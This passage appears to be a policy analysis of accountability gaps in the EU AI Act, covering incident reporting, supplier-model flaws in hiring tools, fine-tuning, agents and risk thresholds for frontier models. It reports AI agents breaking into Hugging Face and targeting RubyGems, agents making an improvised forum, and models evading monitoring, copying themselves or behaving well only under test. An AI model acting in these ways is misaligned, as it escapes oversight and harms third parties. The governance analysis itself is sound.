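Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones, which seems the most plausible reading. OpenAI was already the provider of Sol, so it had reporting duties for that model. If only unreleased models had carried out the same attack, OpenAI might not have had to report it, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same harm.

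OpenAI's handling of less serious incidents suggests that a company can read the reporting duty narrowly. Independent security researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026. OpenAI said that the agents had done harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that the company had filed no formal incident report. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv wrote that it had not, whereas The Next Web, citing the Commission, wrote that it had. Nobody has shown measurable harm in that case, so it is unclear which deadline would apply.

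American state laws have a similar weakness. Fischer and Presta write that California requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and that from 2027 New York and Illinois will require them within 72 hours. But no AI breakout so far has clearly met these laws' definition of such an incident.

Incident reporting also comes too late to check the original decision. Somebody at OpenAI judged it safe enough to run the test with models that had "reduced cyber refusals" (the company's words, quoted by Hendrix), and no outsider had to see the reasons beforehand.

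The company later published a technical report and allowed METR to investigate. The Commission's inquiries could still lead to consequences for this decision. However, DIGITAL SME observes that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it.

Providers of high-risk systems have their own duty under Article 73 to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities. The European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance that these reports should allow authorities to take timely corrective measures. The duty will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027.

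### A hiring tool with a flaw in the underlying model

Suppose the firm that licenses its model to the CV company updates the model in 2028, and the new version often fails to recognise foreign degrees. Each year the tool screens 500 qualified women with such degrees (all figures in this example are invented). Before the update, it wrongly rejected 75 of them, or 15 per cent. After the update, it wrongly rejects 150, or 30 per cent.

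The extra 75 rejections raise the rejection rate for all 10,000 qualified women from 8 to 8.75 per cent, still within the company's limit of 9. If the company checks only this overall rate in its next six-monthly test, it will miss the flaw.

| Company | Main duties under the Act | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Use the tool as instructed, oversee it and tell the CV company about risks | Whom the tool rejected, but seldom who was qualified |
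| CV company | Keep the remaining risk acceptable throughout the tool's life | How the tool treats each group, if it tests for this |
| Model provider | Document the model for companies that build on it and agree what help to give them | What changed in the model, but not necessarily how it affects recruitment |

Under the Act, the CV company answers for the whole tool, including the part it bought. It could have tested the new version before switching, or kept the old version for as long as the supplier offered it. It cannot excuse itself by blaming the supplier, and all four elements of accountability are present for its decision to keep selling the tool.

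The model provider also made a decision when it released the update, but it never had to consider whether the error was acceptable in recruitment. Article 53 requires it to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. The minimum content includes the model's intended tasks and the type and origin of its training data, but not its error rates for women with foreign degrees. Signatories of the Code also promise to answer these companies' further questions, normally within 14 days, but the CV company has to know what to ask.

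Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*). The provider and supplier negotiate the details themselves, and a small recruitment company that buys access on a large supplier's standard terms has little power to demand early warning of every change.

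During the Digital Omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted to extend Article 25's duties to providers of general-purpose models. One report supported the idea only with an exception for providers that clearly rule out high-risk uses, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter #99. This exception would recreate the loophole in the Council's 2022 position, which let a provider avoid regulation through its terms of use.

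Article 55 is unlikely to help either. One recruitment tool that discriminates is a serious matter for its applicants but hardly a systemic risk. If 40 recruitment companies used the same model, there would be a stronger case for calling the flaw systemic, but the model provider might not know that all 40 had the same problem. Meyers and colleagues also point out that providers of models below the systemic-risk class and the companies that build on those models have no duty to share information about serious incidents with one another.

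There is a good case for making one company answer for the finished product, because an applicant or an authority then knows whom to approach and the companies cannot spend years blaming each other. Meyers and colleagues accept this for the period before sale. After sale, they argue, unforeseen harm is more likely and responsibility more diffuse, so every company in the chain should have to share what the others need to resolve an incident. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum similarly says in an interview with 高 that the company behind the core technology shares responsibility with the organisation that provides the final application.

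The CV company can also complain to the AI Office, whose channel for companies that build on others' models covers failures in documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity. This helps if the supplier withheld information it had to provide, but not if the documentation was complete and the model was bad at reading foreign degrees.

The gap in responsibility therefore concerns the flaw in the model more than the CV tool. Each of the 40 companies would have to find the same flaw separately and could face an order or a fine, while the company that could fix it for all of them might have broken no rule.

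### A company that fine-tunes the model

The CV company could instead fine-tune the model, training it further on the company's own examples. Under the Commission's guidelines for model providers, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25. Fine-tuning for a recruitment tool might take 10^20 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the limit.

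This makes little difference to the CV company, which is responsible for the tool as a high-risk provider anyway. It matters more when the finished product is not high-risk. Even light fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A company that did this to an open-weight model and sold the result as a general assistant would probably be neither a model provider nor a high-risk provider, so it would not have to judge whether the increased risk was acceptable.

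The original provider should have considered this possibility, because Article 55 covers risks from the use of its model. If it offers fine-tuning on its own servers, it can also check the training data and test the result, but it can't do this when others modify weights it has published. The Commission's limit is only guidance, and the Commission could apply a stricter test to modifications that remove safeguards. Until it does, there may be no one who has to decide whether the modified model's risks are acceptable.

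Computing power is a weak stand-in for risk, and Meyers and colleagues include fine-tuning and distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, among their reasons. Their objection is sound, although Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the project behind the paper, have an interest in how the EU draws this line.

### Agents whose purpose the user sets

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, fit poorly into rules that start from the provider's intended purpose. A company might sell an agent for general office work, and a personnel manager might then use it for recruitment by telling it to read 300 applications and invite the ten best candidates.

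*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent's intended purpose is the one its provider states in the instructions and advertising. A provider that never mentioned recruitment can argue that it had no duty to test the agent for that use.

Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The manager's employer may therefore have taken on the duties in Article 9, including testing against thresholds set in advance, because a member of staff typed a one-sentence instruction. It is unclear whether a single instruction legally changes a system's purpose. Even if it does, the employer has no test results and probably doesn't know it has become a provider.

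Testing an agent beforehand is also difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. In a later round, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Careful tests at Anthropic would not have predicted the losses at the newspaper. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude more generally that the Act relies on stable risks and clearly separate roles, and that agents undermine both.

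The employer can do something about the risk, because it knows that it is hiring people and that the law forbids discrimination. The agent's provider could also detect recruitment requests and refuse them or show a warning. If courts treat recruitment as an obvious use of an office agent, the provider will struggle to claim that it was never part of the agent's purpose. On the stricter reading of Article 25, the Act does name a decision-maker, but that party never consciously decided to accept the risk, so an authority has no reasoning to examine.

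### Compensation for the person harmed

Where regulators do not act, companies could still face civil liability. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a company's fault caused the harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require the victim to prove fault. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which could include the provider of a flawed model. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost job interview. The women the CV tool wrongly rejected would have to rely mainly on discrimination law, usually in a claim against the employer, which knows less about the flaw than either the CV company or the model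 provider.

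## Which approach suits frontier models

The gaps in accountability raise the question of whether the EU should regulate frontier models more like ordinary products. In a full product safety approach, someone other than the company sets the acceptance criterion, and an independent body checks the product against it before sale. The rules for aircraft come close to this. The AI Act's high-risk rules follow this approach only in part, because the maker of a CV tool sets its own error limit and assesses its own compliance. Under the Code of Practice, each provider of a frontier model writes its own criteria and applies them.

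### The case for a product safety approach

A company that profits from a release should not decide how much risk the release may impose on others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set such limits, because most of the harm would fall on society, not the company.

Suppose a company worth €20 billion expects to earn €500 million from a new model, which has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a cyberattack that does €100 billion of damage. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most €200 million and the release makes commercial sense. For society, the expected damage is €1 billion, which exceeds the company's gain even if customers benefit by another €300 million. An honest company can therefore make the wrong decision if it considers only its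 own gains and losses.

An outside benchmark also makes companies comparable. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and every manufacturer works to the same figure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with frontier AI, where many companies look at marginal risk, which is how much a new model raises risk above some baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the company's own previous model or competitors' models. If it rises with every release, the total risk can grow a great deal without any company recording a large increase.

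This argument assumes that the outside benchmark contains a limit, as EU toy safety law does with its limit values and lists of prohibited substances. *Can We Protect Human Rights with a Product Compliance Regulation?*, a post on the blog of the International Association of Constitutional Law, describes the AI Act as the first product compliance law with almost no clearly quantified criteria. The EU could therefore extend the high-risk rules to frontier models and still have no common limit for them.

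Independent assessment can also earn trust that a company's own assurances cannot, because an independent assessor can refuse to certify. But competence alone does not make an assessor trustworthy. Levy and Perl cite an objection by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt that the Act treats acceptable risk and trustworthiness as the same thing. Even if a certificate shows that experts found a risk acceptable, the public may have good reason to distrust those experts, for example because the company chose and paid them.

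### Whether frontier models meet the preconditions

Product safety law usually depends on knowing what a product is for. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 article, reports that general-purpose AI risked falling outside the EU's product safety rules for this reason. But an authority can limit a few catastrophic harms without a complete list of uses. For example, testers can measure how much a model would help someone build biological weapons, even though no provider intends that use.

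Koessler and colleagues similarly answer that a regulator can specify which effects count. They are responding to people who compare general-purpose AI with electricity, whose producers are not responsible for everything customers do with it. Koessler and colleagues think limits are especially justified for single events that cause large-scale harm and involve no downstream developer who could be held responsible.

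There is more evidence from past failures for some risks than for others. Decades of ordinary cybercrime provide at least a baseline for attacks that use AI. Databases of AI incidents also exist, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that many rely on voluntary reports and may mainly contain incidents that attracted attention. There are hardly any relevant historical data on loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face gave researchers one serious incident to study, but they can't estimate from it how often such incidents happen.

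Experts also lack a stable consensus on good practice. Many safeguards are so new that nobody knows how well they work over time. If an outside body had to certify a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, it could repeat the company's tests, but it would have little other evidence of how long the filter would keep working.

Standards have so far developed more slowly than the technology. Most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and address narrow systems. Most of the main standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished three years after the Commission requested them, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks of each other.

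A standard can also make a mistake harder to correct. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) gives the example of EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which lawmakers designed to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the idea, because catching only the larger fish removed the stock most likely to produce large fish in future.

These problems apply mainly to detailed technical rules. A test of hacking ability can become useless within months, but a limit on the probability of a billion-euro cyberattack does not go out of date when models improve. Such a limit also leaves companies free to find better safeguards, an advantage that Koessler and colleagues note.

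### The case for criteria set by the provider

A provider knows its model better than anyone else. OpenAI, for example, discovered the honesty problems of GPT-6.1 Astra before any outsider could have. But a company knows only part of what determines risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about society's weak points. Anyone choosing between a cyberattack tier of 50 per cent and one of 60 needs both kinds of information. A company also can't work out from knowledge of its model how much harm other people should have to accept.

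Companies can also revise capability tiers quickly. If a new technique makes a hacking test too easy, a company can replace the test within days, while a standards committee might need years. But a company can loosen a tier just as quickly. Anthropic replaced the central commitment of its policy in February 2026 when it no longer considered the old one workable.

The hardest objection for supporters of public limits is that fixed limits would be guesses. Koessler and colleagues, who want such limits, concede that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A regulator could set the limit too low and keep useful models off the market, or set it too high and officially approve a dangerous level of risk. Khutsishvili (2025) goes further in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, arguing that the Act's definition of risk assumes that harms are foreseeable and that their probability can be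 reasonably estimated. In Khutsishvili's view, neither is true of foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, so conventional risk assessment can give regulators false confidence.

That is a good argument for limits that regulators can revise, but a weaker one for letting companies set the limits. A company's tier is also a guess about how much ability is too dangerous. Because the tier is a score on a hacking test and not a probability of harm, it is harder for outsiders to see what the company has guessed.

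### The case against criteria set by the provider

The conflict of interest remains even when a company follows every procedure. Palumbo (2026) notes in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that companies have an interest in choosing the risk management policies that suit them best commercially. Having to write tiers in advance makes companies less tempted to move them after a test, but it may also tempt them to produce artificially low estimates of risk, as Koessler and colleagues warn about fixed limits.

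Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies have equally capable models ready, and either model would raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack from 2 to 5 per cent. Each company can argue that its release adds almost no risk because the other is about to release anyway. Both go ahead, and the chance rises by at least 3 percentage points, although neither has recorded an increase. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

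There is also no minimum level of safety that all providers share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, gave one provider's framework 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk the provider would accept. The provider promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without specifying what that was. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave out the safety margins that the Code requires.

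The lack of a minimum matters more for frontier models than for recruitment software. A bad CV tool harms people who apply to the employers using it, and a more careful competitor protects the applicants its own tool screens. But a criminal can choose the least protected model on the market and use it against anyone, so one company's caution does little to protect the public if another is careless.

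### What kind of regulation the EU has created

Palumbo regards the duties on systemic risk in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act as a distinct kind of regulation. Under data protection law, companies also assess risks, but these are risks to fundamental rights, which the law defines. The duties on systemic risk extend to public security and society as a whole, which are politically contested and have no clear legal definition. A company that manages these risks makes choices that normally belong to legislatures and public authorities. Palumbo calls this power, which the Commission supervises, "quasi-regulatory".

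In the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice limited the powers that public bodies may delegate to private ones, and later case law has developed these limits to keep political choices with the legislature. Palumbo thinks lawyers should examine whether the AI Act breaks these limits, but does not conclude that it does.

Palumbo's most worrying examples come from the Digital Services Act, under which online platforms may decide to restrict lawful speech. A risk tier for cyberattacks restricts people's rights much less. With frontier models, the main concern is that a private company may restrict too little and expose the public to a risk that no elected body accepted.

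Ebers finds that the same duties do not fit the usual idea of risk-based regulation, in which someone estimates how likely a particular harm is and how bad it would be. Ebers argues that systemic risk concerns effects on the EU market or society as a whole, which nobody can specify or measure in that way. Ebers also considers the threshold of 10^25 operations a political choice, because France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

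The Code has since addressed part of this criticism. Signatories must describe scenarios of harm and estimate their probability and severity, so they must at least attempt ordinary risk assessment. It is still unclear how they should calculate the risk. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method in either the Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines.

Carey objects that the law makes uncertainty permanent. Whether a model has high-impact capabilities depends on what the most advanced models can do, so the category changes whenever they improve. The Act also largely leaves defining the risks to the Code and the companies. Carey predicts that companies will concentrate on risks they can measure, and notes that a draft of the Code had moved fundamental rights to a list of further risks for consideration. The final Code partly supports this prediction, because its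 four mandatory risks do not include discrimination or privacy.

But product safety law would not remove the uncertainty Carey describes. The high-risk rules also contain open terms such as "appropriate" accuracy, and nobody knows exactly what the next frontier model will be able to do. The legislature can still decide who bears the consequences of that uncertainty. It could allow a release until somebody shows the model is dangerous, or forbid it until the company shows the model is safe enough.

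Almada and Petit examine the limits of product safety law in *Between the rock of product safety and the hard place of fundamental rights* (2025). They describe the Act as a hybrid of two legal traditions with different structures, which can fail if lawmakers ignore the differences. In another version of the article, they compare the Act to a medley that may deliver too little of both product safety and rights protection.

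They develop the argument through three themes from the study of law and technology. The first is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than law. The second is the regulatory lens, the way legal categories shape what regulators notice. The third is path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep working as they did before.

This warning is serious for discrimination and manipulation, which product safety bodies have little experience of judging. It is weaker for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which mainly cause death, injury and economic damage. Safety regulators have always dealt with similar harms, though from more familiar products.

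### A sudden jump in one dangerous ability

In the invented example, an AI company's last four models broke into a simulated network in 12, 20, 31 and 41 per cent of attempts. The company expects the next model to score about 50 per cent, but it scores 88.

The Code prepares the company for this to some extent. With the 12-point safety margin, the previous model had already reached the 50 per cent tier, so the company had to define a higher one. Suppose it chose 75 per cent and outlined the safeguards it would need. The new model is clearly above that tier, and the company may not proceed, even with its own use of the model, until it considers the risk acceptable. Because the new model is obviously not "similarly safe" to the old one, outside evaluators must also test it if the company can find qualified ones.

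After that, the Code offers less help. The safeguards are only outlined, and scores on the test are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish a model that could break into a small firm from one that could break into a bank. The company needs a harder test and a new top tier just when it has a valuable model waiting for release. It could choose a test on which this model scores just below the new tier. The AI Office might see the new tier only a week before the release, and the company would not need its permission.

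Under a full product safety regime, an outside body would have to approve the model, so the company could not sell it while the dispute continued. But that body would depend on rules written before the jump. Suppose a standard required filters to block 95 per cent of requests for help with attacks. If the remaining 5 per cent led to attacks that succeeded at the rates in the company's test, the share of malicious requests that succeeded would have more than doubled, from about 2 in 100 with the old model to more than 4 in 100 with the new one, while the filter still met the standard.

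A duty to follow the state of the art, like the one in the high-risk rules, would help because the company could not rely on the old standard alone. The greater weakness is that product safety checks normally only have to be done before sale, but a dangerous model can be stolen or escape earlier, while the company is still using it internally. A regime for frontier models would need to start as early as the Code does and give an outside body the power to refuse approval.

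Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could oblige a company to notify the regulator, which might have a right of veto or have to give its permission. The regulator would only have to require a stop whenever a result exceeded the company's forecast by a certain amount, without predicting which ability would improve suddenly.

### A very unlikely but catastrophic loss of control

Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that a particular model escapes human control and causes a million deaths range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 a year, with a middle estimate of 1 in 100,000. The middle estimate gives an expected 10 deaths a year, which makes the risk look modest, but the full range runs from 0.1 to 1,000.

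Testing could not settle the disagreement. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 100,000 a year, the company would need to run the system for about 300,000 years without one. Even with 20 identical copies running at once, that would take 15,000 years.

Limits from other industries are not much help either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch nuclear regulator makes its limit much stricter as the number of deaths rises:

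| Deaths in one accident | Maximum probability per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000,000 (extending the formula far beyond normal accidents) | 1 in a million billion |

No company could show that a frontier model met the last limit. A body that applied product safety law strictly would have to refuse any advanced model if it could not rule out loss of control. If it accepted evidence of careful procedures instead, its certificate would be weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. The later stages of product safety law would also fail, because nobody can recall a model that no longer responds to instructions, and a fine would come too late.

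The Code avoids some of these difficulties by measuring models' abilities. A model that cannot evade monitoring, copy itself to other computers or carry out long plans is unlikely to escape control, and testers can check for each ability without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. This approach is sensible as long as models lack at least one of the abilities needed to escape control.

Once a model has the abilities needed to cause harm, safety depends on whether it would use them and whether the safeguards would stop it. A model might behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. The company then has to decide how much good behaviour is enough, and companies' criteria for this decision are particularly weak. OpenAI described most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The provider that scored 4 per cent for its risk tolerance had no criteria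 for accepting the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Companies' separate decisions can also add up to a risk that nobody has accepted. If ten companies each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every year, and their risks are independent, the combined chance is about 1 per cent a year and almost 10 per cent over a decade. The public would then face about ten times the risk that each company had accepted, even if every company kept to its own limit. Only a public authority could set a limit on the total.

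Such an authority would still lack reliable probabilities, but it could decide who has to prove what. For instance, once a model could evade monitoring, the company might have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and wait for outside reviewers to accept it. Ziosi and colleagues caution that methods for writing safety cases for frontier AI are still at an early stage, and that it is unclear whether they suit such a fast-changing technology. Even so, outside reviewers can reject an argument they find weak without calculating the probability of catastrophe.

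### Risk limits set by a regulator

Koessler and colleagues distinguish between thresholds for computing power, capability and risk. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, so it should be used only to identify models that need a closer look. Capability is a better indicator and should trigger safeguards. A risk threshold sets how likely a given amount of harm may be. They recommend using risk thresholds to set the capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

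Suppose a regulator ruled that no model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over €1 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points. A hypothetical company estimates that 200 criminal groups would try to misuse its model. It then estimates how many would get past the safeguards, and how much the model would increase each group's chance of carrying out such an attack.

| Groups that get past the safeguards | Increase in each group's yearly chance | Total increase | Result |
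|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 points | 0.5 points | Above the limit |
| 2 | 0.05 points | 0.1 points | Just within the limit |
| 10 | 0.005 points | 0.05 points | Within the limit |

The first two rows show the advantage of this method. The company can calculate that its safeguards may let through at most 2 of the 200 groups, so outsiders can examine the reason for its standard. The last row shows the danger that the company could release the model without improving anything, just by dividing one uncertain estimate by ten.

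A regulator would therefore have to check the estimates and might need to make its own. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that no assessor can easily steer the result. For biological weapons, a different group could assess each step, with one estimating how much a model helps with ideas and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. They also recommend that, for now, risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. With estimates as uncertain as those in the table, exceeding the limit might lead to further tests or a review by the regulator rather than an automatic ban.

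Regulators in other industries have set risk limits by looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, copying limits from elsewhere or, more rarely, weighing costs against benefits. The maritime industry worked out how much benefit aviation provided for each death it caused and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work well for AI, because the ratio measures benefit by company revenue, which misses much of the value of a scientific discovery.

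Later researchers are less certain that regulators should lead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies themselves state the maximum risk they would accept, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm. Ziosi and colleagues regard tying acceptance criteria to real harms as an unsolved problem, which they assign to developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public. They mention regulators when discussing how to make companies apply criteria consistently. They also cite proposals for public consultation and for panels representing different interests.

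These positions can be reconciled. Companies and researchers are well placed to determine what a model would have to do to cause a given harm, while a panel of citizens can advise on how much harm is tolerable. But if companies set different limits, a public authority has to choose one, or the least cautious company will in effect choose for everyone. The EU could begin with a few limits for mass death and very large economic damage. Ziosi and colleagues stress that criteria based on capability are poorly suited to fundamental rights, so risks to those rights would need a different method.

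### A harmonised standard for frontier models

A harmonised standard could make test results comparable across companies by specifying how well protected a simulated network must be, how long testers should try to break in, and which baseline companies should use for marginal risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, has proposed a benchmarking institute. Such a body could update the tests more often than a standards committee.

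Letting the committee decide how much risk is acceptable would be a mistake. The people who write standards for high-risk systems have said that they lack the authority to set limits for fundamental rights, and deciding how many deaths are tolerable is at least as political. A standard that set no limit on acceptable risk would give companies more legal protection without necessarily making their models safer, so a standard would be more useful after a public authority had set the limits.

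### Common rules adopted by the Commission

Article 56(9) lets the Commission adopt common rules faster than the EU could pass a new law. These rules would bind every provider, so they could set the minimum standard that the current system lacks. For example, the Commission could define one risk tier for cyberattacks and one for loss of control that would each trigger an outside review, and allow companies to set stricter tiers.

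Common rules may cover the subjects that Article 56(2) lists for codes of practice. These include measures against systemic risk, which must be proportionate and take account of severity and probability. Koessler and colleagues suggest that risk thresholds could ensure this. The Commission can therefore argue that a common limit would only put an existing duty into practice.

A company could reply that setting an acceptable probability of mass death is an essential political choice, which the legislature cannot leave to the Commission. Palumbo's concern about delegating political choices also extends to the Commission as supervisor. The company's argument is stronger against a general limit on deaths than against a rule that certain test results lead to a review. The Commission's favourable August 2025 opinion of the Code is also a practical obstacle, though the serious incidents of 2026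 would give the Commission reasons to reconsider.

### Mandatory outside audits

The Digital Services Act requires outside audits of how the largest online platforms manage systemic risk. The AI Act has no equivalent for frontier models, although Palumbo treats the two sets of duties as the same kind of regulation. The Code requires independent evaluators to test models, with exceptions, but it applies only to companies that have signed it. In the United States, an Illinois law of July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

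An audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own safety margin, given evaluators too little time or changed a tier after a disappointing test. Auditors could do this even if nobody agreed on the right level of risk, so the EU could introduce audits before setting limits. It would still have to keep auditors from depending on a few large clients, perhaps by having the AI Office assign auditors to companies and collect the fees.

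How much an audit could achieve depends on the criterion the auditors apply. If the invented company had set its cyberattack tier at 60 per cent, auditors who checked only whether it followed its own Framework would have to approve the release of a model that scored 41 per cent, even with the 12-point margin. If a common tier of 50 per cent applied to all companies, the auditors would have to object.
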